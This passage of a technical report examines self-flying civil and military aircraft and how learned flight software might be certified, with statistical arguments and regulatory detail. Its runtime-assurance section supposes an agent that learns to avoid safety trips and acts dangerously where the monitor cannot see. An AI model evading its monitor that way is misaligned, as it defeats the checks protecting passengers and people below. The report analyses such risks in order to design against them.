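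Pilots also do not always respond as the model assumes. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when a table assumes that pilots always respond in the same way. According to FAA figures in The Air Current, only 65 percent of pilots comply with climb advisories and 70 percent with descend advisories. If two pilots in an encounter decide independently, both comply about 46 percent of the time, and only one complies, as happened at Überlingen, about 44 percent of the time.

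Traffic will also change. EUROCONTROL based its encounters mainly on flights from 2015 and 2016 and did not model future operations, so it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa once airlines start using it.

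## Civil aircraft that fly themselves: Merlin, Reliable Robotics, Wisk and Garmin Autoland

ACAS X only advises on how to avoid other aircraft, but other civil systems now fly whole trips, from take-off to landing. Their makers often call them AI, but most of the software that moves the controls appears to be a conventional autopilot. The clearest example of machine learning is the software Merlin, a Boston company, uses to interpret air traffic controllers' speech.

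### Merlin: a learned listener and a conventional autopilot

In 2026 a CNN reporter sat beside a test pilot in a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, as Merlin's system flew it over Rhode Island. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes how a mock controller gave instructions by radio and the system answered in a computerised voice. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to its new course. The system later landed the aircraft in a slight crosswind.

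In Merlin's autonomous flight system, a communication system converts spoken headings, altitudes and speeds into commands, and a flight control computer directs the aircraft's path, according to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*.

The communication system uses machine learning, but the flight control computer looks much more like an autopilot. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a presentation by a Merlin certification manager, calls it an "advanced autopilot" and lists gain scheduling among its functions. Gain scheduling changes an autopilot's gains to suit the flight conditions. For example, the force from an elevator grows with the square of airspeed, so the same deflection produces about four times as much force at 160 knots as at 80. A gain that suits the landing approach would be far too high in cruise.

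Merlin's founder, Matt George, gives a different impression in *Physical AI and the Future of Flight* (2026), where he describes a single "brain" that could fly many types of aircraft and becomes smarter with each flight. The certification record is better evidence of what moves the controls. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that Merlin and New Zealand's regulator reached a separate agreement on machine learning, which covers language processing. A neural network in the flight control computer would presumably have needed such an agreement too. *Certification of Disruptive Tech in NZ* (Pages, 2024), a presentation by an engineer working on Merlin's certification, also describes machine learning as only one component of a larger system.

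### What the Alaska flights showed

The best public data on Merlin's system comes from an earlier version, which the company flew on Alaskan cargo routes in June 2023 under an FAA contract. People chose the destination and most of the route, which pilots planned as a series of waypoints. The pilots lined up on the runway and released the brakes, and the system then took off, followed the waypoints and landed. Once the system let pilots change the heading, they did so an average of 14 times per flight, often to avoid clouds.

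Merlin's *Development of non-system specific technology to integrate uncrewed aircraft systems* (2023) reports 453 radio messages to the aircraft, a Caravan, over 12 flights. Only 37 required a change in its flight, such as a new heading or altitude. Others were questions about where it would park, or instructions to follow an aircraft that the pilot first had to find by eye. One controller called the Caravan a Navajo, a different type of aircraft, then corrected the mistake.

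Those 37 instructions average about three per flight. If the software misunderstood one in 100 (an invented rate), this would happen about once every 32 flights. As with the turn that Search corrected, limits on bank or load factor would not stop the mistake. The pilot can catch it when authorising the system's proposal, but only if they have heard the instruction and compare the two.

The system attempted 41 landings, and pilots took over in two of them. In one, the crew landed by hand because a storm over Fairbanks was producing a 23-knot crosswind with gusts to 33. In the other, an automatic weather station had reported a crosswind of less than one knot, but the aircraft was drifting too much ten feet above the runway, and the pilots disengaged the system. After landing, they saw a windsock that suggested about 15 knots. The system had a crosswind limit, but an inaccurate wind report can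 make such a limit ineffective.

A sensor problem also disrupted one of the 41 take-offs. The navigation unit had not aligned properly, so the system had the wrong heading. The crew left the runway, waited for the unit to correct itself and tried again. Losing the data link would have mattered less, because the ground station could only monitor the flight.

These were research flights with a prototype, partly on gravel runways, so the intervention rate is weak evidence of how the 2026 version performs. Merlin still plans to keep a pilot aboard at first. Its chief technology officer, Tim Burns, called the approach "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit" in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026).

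### Reliable Robotics: the pilot moves to the ground

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company that also modifies Caravans, leaves radio calls to a person on the ground. The aircraft therefore needs no learned speech software, but it depends on a data link.

The Air Current describes Reliable's system as an advanced autopilot that stays on during taxi, take-off, cruise and landing. Reliable plans to certify it to a higher level of reliability than conventional autopilots. The description suggests the system uses conventional control, though it doesn't rule out learned components.

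In November 2023 Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan for about 12 minutes with nobody aboard. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, with observers on the ground near the aircraft. In October 2026 the company began flights at Albuquerque International Sunport in New Mexico under a three-year federal programme. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically at the airport, which handles both civil and military traffic. The company plans cargo flights from there to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

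The FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard in Albuquerque, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, which matters when comparing that flight with others. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that another company's Caravan flew 3,199 miles without control inputs from its safety pilot. This is good evidence of routine reliability, but the pilot was there to deal with anything unusual.

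Reliable's remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety and answers controllers' instructions, but flying the aircraft by hand over a satellite link would be difficult. Oxford (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*, describes links through two satellite networks. One uses geostationary satellites, about 22,000 miles up, so a signal relayed through them takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the ground. The other, Iridium, uses satellites about 485 miles up, which cuts the minimum to around 0.005 seconds. Distance causes only part of the delay. Merlin's crew in Alaska had a lag of one to three seconds on Iridium phone calls. At 80 knots an aircraft travels about 82 metres in two seconds, so a remote pilot with that delay could not correct for a gust just above the runway. The autopilot therefore has to land the aircraft, while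 the remote pilot decides whether the landing should go ahead.

Reliable adds ground-based radio links near busy airports. If every link fails, the autopilot can keep flying, but nobody can answer air traffic control, so the aircraft needs a lost-link routine. NASA has hired the company to demonstrate procedures for lost links and for unreliable or missing GPS, according to AIN's *NASA Taps Reliable's Pilotless Caravan Airport UAS Integration* (2025).

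The aircraft also has to avoid traffic without a pilot looking out of the window. RoboticsTomorrow's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect and Avoid Testing for the FAA* (2026) reports that ACAS X behaved differently near airports than it did en route. A standard based only on cruising flight would not account for this difference.

### Wisk: one supervisor for three aircraft

Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing the Generation 6, a four-seat electric air taxi that takes off and lands vertically and is meant to carry passengers without a pilot from the start. In July 2026 Wisk announced that one person on the ground had supervised three of the aircraft in a simulation with NASA, alongside regular air traffic. Daleo (2026) reports in *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* that the work will inform standards for airspace and communication with controllers, as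 well as new "Automated Flight Rules" that Wisk has proposed.

The ratio matters commercially, because an air taxi with its own full-time remote pilot frees a seat for a passenger but still requires a pilot's salary. Suppose each of the three aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will then need it at once about 2.8 percent of the time, or about 17 minutes in a ten-hour shift. Real problems also tend to occur together. A thunderstorm over a landing site could affect all three aircraft, so each must be able to stay safe while the supervisor deals with another.

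A simulation of supervision shows that the human role is changing from flying an aircraft to managing a small fleet, which leaves more of the immediate decisions to the software. It can't establish how much of the aircraft's own software is learned from data.

### Garmin Autoland: a fixed goal

Garmin Autoland takes over in an emergency and lands the aircraft. Someone aboard can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, sends controllers its destination and flies the approach and landing. The choice of airport has to allow for fuel, terrain, weather and runway length, and engineers can write rules for all of these. A simple set of rules would discard every runway that is too short or out of range and choose the nearest of the rest.

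Autoland is almost certainly conventional automation rather than machine learning. The FAA first certified it in 2020, according to King Air Magazine, and in 2024 Pages still listed the lack of a framework for statistical methods among the obstacles to certifying machine learning.

The first reported emergency landing by Garmin Autoland was on December 20, 2025, near Denver, Colorado. A Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers had lost cabin pressure. Early reports said the pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* still has that claim in its headline, but an update below it calls the activation a conscious crew decision. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports more precisely that the system activated automatically at 23,000 feet and the pilots chose not to disengage it because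 conditions were complex. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that the pilots had put on oxygen masks.

Garmin confirmed the activation and landing, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and the system had activated. But the landing did not rescue an unconscious crew, and one success is too small a sample to establish reliability, since even a system that failed one time in three would probably succeed on its first use.

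The table compares the three systems fitted to conventional aeroplanes. Merlin's column describes the 2023 version.

| | Merlin | Reliable Robotics | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Pilot aboard | Remote pilot | Designers: land at a suitable airport |
| Who chooses the route | Pilot, following controllers' instructions | Remote pilot, following controllers' instructions | Autoland |
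| What chooses the control inputs | Flight control computer | Autopilot | Autoland |
| Limits | Crosswind limit; clear weather only | Pre-approved paths in an early test | A suitable runway within range |
| If the data link fails | The flight continues; the link only carries monitoring data | Another link, then a lost-link routine | It does not need a remote pilot |
| If a sensor fails | Pilot takes over | Remaining sensors; procedures for GPS loss | Remaining sensors, or a pilot who is able to fly |
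| Who can take over | Pilot aboard | Safety pilot, when aboard; the remote pilot can redirect the aircraft | Pilot aboard, if able to fly |

### Two pilots, one or none

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with more than 79,000 members in the United States and Canada, opposes replacing pilots with automation. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that the most important safety feature on an airline flight "will always be two well-trained and rested pilots". George's counterargument is that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents.

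The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it doesn't count the accidents that pilots prevent. Suppose there are 100 accidents, 80 of them due to human error, and pilots prevent another 500 (an invented number) that faults or bad weather would have caused. Automation that eliminated all 80 but prevented only 400 of the 500 would have 120 accidents. It would have to prevent 420, or 84 percent, to keep the total at 100. The 80 percent figure also doesn't account for new errors by the people who write the software or supervise it from the ground.

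Ambrosi's statement contains no data, but the cases in this report provide some. The captain of Qantas Flight 72 recognised that a display was unreliable, and Merlin's test pilots noticed a crosswind that the weather station had missed. These examples show why a pilot is useful, but they are less helpful for judging whether an airliner needs two.

A second pilot is a good backup if the first has a heart attack. If the cabin loses pressure, though, a second pilot is a poor backup because both breathe the same air, and Autoland is better. The King Air landing therefore supports the developers' claim that automation can make a crewed aircraft safer, but it doesn't show that the crew was unnecessary.

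The two sides also partly have different aircraft in mind. Merlin's first civil targets include cargo, medical and firefighting flights, which often have one pilot. Its report puts Alaska's accident rate from 2008 to 2017 at 2.35 times that of the rest of the United States, and attributes part of this to terrain and weather. Merlin's pilots in Alaska reported a lower workload with the system on, though they were the company's own test crew. Adding automation to such flights does not remove a pilot. The disagreement is greater over large aircraft, where Burns expects to start with smaller crews. For that, a developer would need evidence that automation plus one pilot is as safe as two pilots, which neither the 80 percent figure nor the Alaska flights provide.

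### Why switching off is not a safe state

A self-driving car in trouble can often pull over, but George (2026) points out in *Why Aviation Is the Hardest Physical AI Problem* that an aircraft has no such easy option. The X-62A's safety trips relied on a pilot aboard to take over. If nobody is aboard, a cut-off that only disconnects the automation leaves the aircraft with no human or automated pilot.

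With the automation off, a well-trimmed aeroplane may fly straight for a while, but a small bank can grow. If the bank angle doubled every 20 seconds (an invented figure), a 2-degree bank would reach 64 degrees after 100 seconds. Holding height at that angle takes about 2.3 g, and nothing would command the extra lift, so the aircraft would descend in a tightening spiral.

An air taxi in a hover has even less time. If its motors stopped 30 metres up, it would hit the ground in about two and a half seconds. Flight termination is also much harder to justify than on a test range, because a Caravan weighs around four tonnes and may be over a town, and Wisk's aircraft will carry passengers.

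The fallback therefore has to be another controller that can finish the flight. Autoland is a useful model because its goal is fixed and it can land without help from the ground. In the Simplex arrangement, it would be the backup controller. But the backup needs working sensors, power and control surfaces, and it may have to fly for an hour to reach a runway.

This is why designers duplicate equipment. Suppose a flight computer has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. With a single computer, the chance of losing control on a one-hour flight is also one in 10,000. With two, the chance that one fails and the other then fails during a one-hour diversion is about one in 50 million. This assumes that the computers fail independently, unlike those on the Qantas A330, which shared a software flaw.

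A failure in learned software is easier to handle when the software only interprets speech. The system can ignore the software's output while the autopilot continues along the last cleared route, much as a crew does after a radio failure. If a learned agent that moves the controls fails, a second controller must be ready to take over immediately.

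## Certification, and what flight tests can prove

Merlin and New Zealand's regulator needed a separate agreement on machine learning even for software that only interprets speech. Approving a learned agent that moves the controls would be much harder. Regulators accept flight-critical software mainly because its developers can trace every part to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a trained network. Flight tests can't replace that tracing, because showing by testing alone that an agent is safe enough for an airliner would take billions of flight hours.

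### Where one in a billion comes from

Civil regulators classify each possible failure of an aircraft system by how severe its effect would be, and they require failures with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how makers of large aeroplanes can meet this rule, and Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists the European probability bands.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
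|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | More than 1 in 100,000 flight hours is acceptable | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | About 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A |

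A failure's classification determines how often it may occur. When Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation "major", it accepted a rate of occurrence 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure. The 2024 edition of the FAA's guidance, the first since 1988, follows an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure of one in a billion comes from. Aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to bring this below one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could kill people. Dividing one accident per 10 million hours equally among them gives a limit of one per billion hours for each.

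### How DO-178C checks ordinary software

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from how long earlier pumps lasted. Software doesn't wear out, and any mistake in it is there from the first flight. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore accept DO-178C, a standard for how engineers write and check software, instead of asking for a failure rate. The software level in the table determines how thorough those checks must be.

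One of the main checks is tracing, in which engineers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and link the code back to the requirements. Suppose an autopilot is required to disconnect if the bank angle exceeds 60 degrees or the airspeed falls below 100 knots. An auditor can find the line of code that does this and ask why each limit was chosen.

Engineers then measure code coverage, which is how much of the code runs during tests based on the requirements. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A adds that each condition in a decision must be shown to change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the autopilot example:

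| Bank angle | Airspeed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70° | 150 knots | Disconnect |
| 30° | 90 knots | Disconnect |
| 30° | 150 knots | Stay connected |

Only the bank angle differs between the top and bottom rows, and only the airspeed differs between the lower two.

If a line of code never runs during testing, the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. Measuring coverage is therefore a way to look for behaviour that no requirement calls for.

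### Why full coverage of a network means so little

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function such as $\max(0,x)$ and repeats this for the next layer. The same lines run whatever the input is. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage.

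If an engineer replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, code coverage would still be 100 percent, although the aircraft would be unflyable. In ordinary software, a rule that turned the aircraft the wrong way on one heading would need its own line of code, so measuring coverage would probably expose it. In a network, the same fault could be spread over thousands of weights that also produce the correct turns.

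A stricter test might require each neuron to be on for at least one input and off for another, but this helps only a little. For one of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, a handful of inputs might meet the requirement while exercising only a handful of the about $10^{90}$ possible combinations of on and off neurons.

Tracing has a similar problem, because no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for learned software, the machine produces the low-level design, and engineers can't trace that design directly to what the system is for. In an earlier gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the two standards bodies explained why existing standards can't be relied on for AI.

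Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small certified computer in the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team found that rounding differences of one part in a million could change a fight. The draft standard therefore requires developers to make sure that the network still performs as it did in training once it is part of the aircraft's system.

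Frozen networks are deterministic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues write that such networks' outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, nevertheless attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. The difficulty is that no document specifies what the output should be for every input.

DO-178C checks code against requirements, so software that correctly implements a bad requirement can pass. For example, the original MCAS and the A330's angle-of-attack filter both worked as their designers had specified.

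### What 21 flights can prove

If tracing doesn't work, a developer might hope to show that an agent is safe by flying it. Suppose that an agent has the same chance $p$ of failing on every flight, and that flights are independent. The chance of $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

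$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the X-62A's 21 flights, if none counted as a failure, the exact upper bound is 13.3 percent per flight. An agent that failed on one flight in eight would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

The same method, extended to allow for failures, gives bounds for other tests described earlier.

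| Test | Failures | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A single flight | 0 | 95% per flight |
| 21 flights | 0 | 13.3% per flight |
| Merlin's 41 landings in Alaska | 2 pilot takeovers | 14.6% per landing |
| 1,670 automatic pull-ups by Auto GCAS | 0 | 0.18% per pull-up |

Twenty-one perfect flights are thus about as informative as 41 landings with two takeovers.

For a failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so after $T$ failure-free hours the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. Showing that the rate is at most one in a billion per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many.

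Even a long airline record may be too short to show that a failure rate is within the limit. The A330's filter caused one accident in 28 million flight hours, a rate well within the limit for a hazardous failure. But the 95 percent upper bound on that rate is about one in six million hours, which exceeds the limit.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion about ordinary software. They considered a target of a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that target, testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

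Leveson and Thomas object that software doesn't fail at random, so a failure rate for it means little. Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect for each input, but argue that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. Their argument also applies to an agent, but only if the test flights include the same mix of situations as later service. The X-62A's flights didn't, because the test team chose the manoeuvres and built up to the hardest ones.

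The calculation can also include evidence from before the flight tests. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after 21 flights without a failure, put the chance of another 21 without one at 22 in 43, or 51 percent. Strong evidence from simulation could justify a much higher figure, but the confidence would then come mostly from the simulation. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

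The safety trips and the safety pilot could have brought the X-62A through all 21 flights even with a terrible agent, so a bound on the agent's own failures would have to count every trip as a failure.

### One system, or 21 different ones?

The 13.3 percent bound assumes the same agent flew every time, but the X-62A's developers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over those flights. If each flight used a different version, the last version flew only once, and one clean flight gives an upper bound of 95 percent.

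This is too harsh if each change was an improvement, because the last version should then be at least as good as the earlier ones. Engineers have tried to predict reliability from the trend in such improvements. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, the share of inputs that one program got wrong fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as its programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would reach the one-in-a-billion target after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

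The trend is also less trustworthy for an agent. Retraining can change every weight in a network, whereas a programmer can correct one line of code without changing the rest. Retraining may therefore fix one bad turn and introduce another in a situation the agent used to handle well. To count earlier flights as evidence for the new version, a team would have to show that it behaves the same way in the situations those flights covered, for example by replaying the recorded inputs. If the new version gives a different command, the replay can't show what would have happened next, because the aircraft would have gone somewhere else.

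### Other kinds of evidence, and what they assume

A simulator could produce three billion flight hours in three hours at the rate Saab's Peter Nilsson gave for a Swedish supercomputer. Advances in computing have largely resolved Butler and Finelli's doubt that anyone could test a flight control system much faster than real time.

The remaining assumption is that the simulator contains every situation that matters. Suppose one flight hour in 10,000 includes something the simulator leaves out, and the agent dangerously mishandles one in 100 of those cases. However long the simulation ran, the agent would still fail dangerously about once in a million flight hours, 1,000 times the target rate.

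Restricting the operating domain reduces the number of situations an agent has to handle. A developer might allow it to fly only in daylight, in clear air and with crosswinds below 10 knots. This assumes the listed conditions include everything that affects the agent, and that the aircraft can detect when it has left the domain. Merlin's aircraft couldn't detect this on the Alaskan landing with the inaccurate wind report. Developers also have little guidance on how to write the list. EASA's guidelines depend on operating domains but don't explain how to define them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a table format.

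Formal verification, as in Reluplex, can cover every input in a range. But it checks only the properties people wrote down, so it can miss dangerous behaviour they didn't think of. Closed-loop proofs also depend on an accurate model of the aircraft, and large networks are hard to verify. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them. A short monitor written to be verified is a much better candidate than an agent with thousands of neurons trained only to score well.

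Test pilots traditionally open up a new aircraft's flight envelope in small steps. If the aircraft handles well at 3 g and at 4 g, they expect it to handle well at 3.5 g, because loads and airflow usually change smoothly. An agent's behaviour may change abruptly. A tiny change in inputs could make Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight selector choose a different policy, so an agent could fly one manoeuvre at 3 g and 4 g and another in between. Expanding the envelope gradually is still worthwhile because it gives the crew more room to recover from early surprises. With an agent, though, good results at the tested points are weaker evidence that untested points are safe, and retraining the agent can invalidate those results.

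### Why the monitor carries the safety case

The remaining approach is to accept that the agent may fail and prove that other parts of the system will keep the aircraft safe if it does. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance first published in 2017, describes a Simplex-like arrangement for aircraft. Engineers verify the monitor, switch and backup thoroughly, so they need to prove much less about the agent.

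The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that an agent gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and that the monitor and backup fail to deal with one such command in 10 million. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens once in a billion hours:

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

A team could support the claim about the agent with 300 clean flight hours, which is an ordinary test programme. Flight testing can't practically support the claim about the monitor, because the monitor would have to catch 30 million dangerous commands without a miss. Engineers have to support that claim by conventional means, such as requirements tracing, test coverage and proof, which they can do because the monitor is ordinary software.

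Multiplying the probability that the agent gives a dangerous command by the probability that the monitor misses it assumes that the two are independent. But an agent that has learned to avoid safety trips may behave dangerously mainly where the monitor can't detect it, and the result would then be far too low. The cautious alternative is to assume, as the XQ-58A team did, that the agent could do anything at any time. The monitor, sensors and backup must then meet the whole safety target without help from the agent.

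Sensors shared by the monitor and backup can also invalidate the calculation. If their common altitude source gives a wrong but believable reading once in a million hours, and each such reading leads to a crash, no improvement to the agent or the monitor can bring the accident rate below that. The FAA's rule for large aeroplanes also forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, so a monitor with one altitude sensor would break the rule however rarely that sensor failed.

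Runtime assurance thus moves the difficult proof to parts that engineers know how to certify, but it doesn't lower the standard those parts must meet. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, assesses runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk. The report still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

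### What regulators accept so far

Regulators have begun with learned software that advises pilots but can't move the controls. Collins Aerospace trained a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The FAA and Collins agreed on the required evidence through an issue paper, the FAA's procedure for settling unusual cases one at a time. The network is at software level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. In December 2025 ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, announced a special condition for frozen neural networks in an Embraer system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway.

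The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its approach is to use existing procedures where possible, start with low-risk functions and approve frozen networks before any that keep learning in service. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency has been slow to write general rules. On September 28, 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

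EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many products. A conference paper by EASA (2026) describes the levels of authority an AI can have. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it acts with little or no real-time human intervention. An agent flying the X-62A with a safety pilot ready to take over would fit Level 2. An agent that kept flying a combat drone after the drone lost its radio link would fit Level 3.

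| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning methods | Authority and software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Mainly supervised learning, completed before flight | AI Levels 1 and 2; no learned parts at software levels A or B |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | AI Levels 1 and 2 |
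| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds AI Level 3 |
| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | Supervised learning, completed before flight | Software levels C and D |

None of these yet gives a developer an approved way to certify an agent trained by reinforcement learning to fly an airliner. NPA 2025-07, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act, comes closest to being a rule. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that a second proposal will apply it to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the second proposal was still to come.

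Proposed Issue 03 is the first of EASA's concept papers to address reinforcement learning, according to a notice from EASA (2026). EASA took comments until August 12, and the paper would not be binding. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the paper, describes a proposal to lower the required software level by one step if an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall. This reduction would not apply to catastrophic failures.

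ARP6983/ED-324 could become the common certification method in the United States and Europe, as DO-178C is for ordinary software. The committee drafting it received about 1,800 comments on its first SAE ballot and missed its June 2026 target. It has left reinforcement learning for a second issue, and a study of what covering it would require is due in June 2027.

A practical reason to leave reinforcement learning until later is that its errors are harder to measure. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a correct answer, so engineers can hold some examples back and measure how often the finished network gets them wrong. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has only a score, and it produces its own training data by acting in a simulator. If several manoeuvres would have been acceptable, there is no single correct command to compare its command with.

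A developer could try to avoid the restriction by training a second network to copy the agent's commands, much as researchers trained networks to copy the ACAS Xu table. That would technically be supervised learning, but the second network would be trained to treat the agent's choices, including its mistakes, as correct answers. A regulator would have good reason to ask how anyone had checked those choices.

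The level C limit might be less of an obstacle than it looks. Under the system-level guidelines that accompany DO-178C, designers can sometimes assign level A to one independent part of a system and level C to another, even when their joint failure would be catastrophic. A learned agent at level C with a monitor and backup at level A would fit that pattern. Bezzecchi and colleagues caution that EASA doesn't allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The developer would have to show that the monitor and backup are independent of the agent.

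The FAA and EASA also differ over what to examine. The draft standard concentrates on how developers choose data, train the network and check each stage. The FAA wants more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and how confident the developer can be in those figures. The FAA's approach is easier to check for low-risk software, where a few hundred thousand simulated or real hours can support the claim. When a failure would be catastrophic, measuring the network can't show that it meets the target, and there is no service record yet to show how well a careful training process substitutes for those measurements.

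Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate US and European requirements could make machine-learning software too expensive to certify. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would all save money if one approval counted in both places. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies agreed in June to hold regular leadership reviews of their work on certification and flight deck automation.

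### Military approval

Military aircraft don't need a civil certificate to fly for their own service. The US armed services judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft, using the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, and they can accept risks that a civil regulator would refuse. For example, a service can clear one aircraft for one series of tests, keep it over an empty range and have a senior official accept the remaining risk. Directive 3000.09 separately governs the use of force.

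Even a very unreliable aircraft can pose little risk to people if it flies over an empty range. Suppose an uncrewed jet crashes once in 1,000 flight hours, and each crash on the range has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone. We would then expect a fatal crash about once in 100 million hours. If the same jet flew over a city, where one crash in ten might kill someone, we would expect one about every 10,000 hours. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, so approval to fly over the range is very weak evidence that it should fly anywhere else.

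When the Air Force announced the X-62A dogfights in April 2024, Colonel Valpiani raised the concern that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

The Air Force has since ordered two types of combat drone and begun flying agents on ordinary F-16s. Both programmes keep the agent separate from the software that stabilises the aircraft, so the Air Force can approve the aircraft and its flight controls by established methods and treat the agent as a replaceable mission program. The public announcements don't describe an airworthiness approval for any agent, and the orders and flights don't necessarily mean that the Air Force has found a way to certify one. If it wants to fly an agent over populated areas without a pilot aboard, it will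 have to decide what evidence about the agent, or about the systems that restrain it, would be enough.
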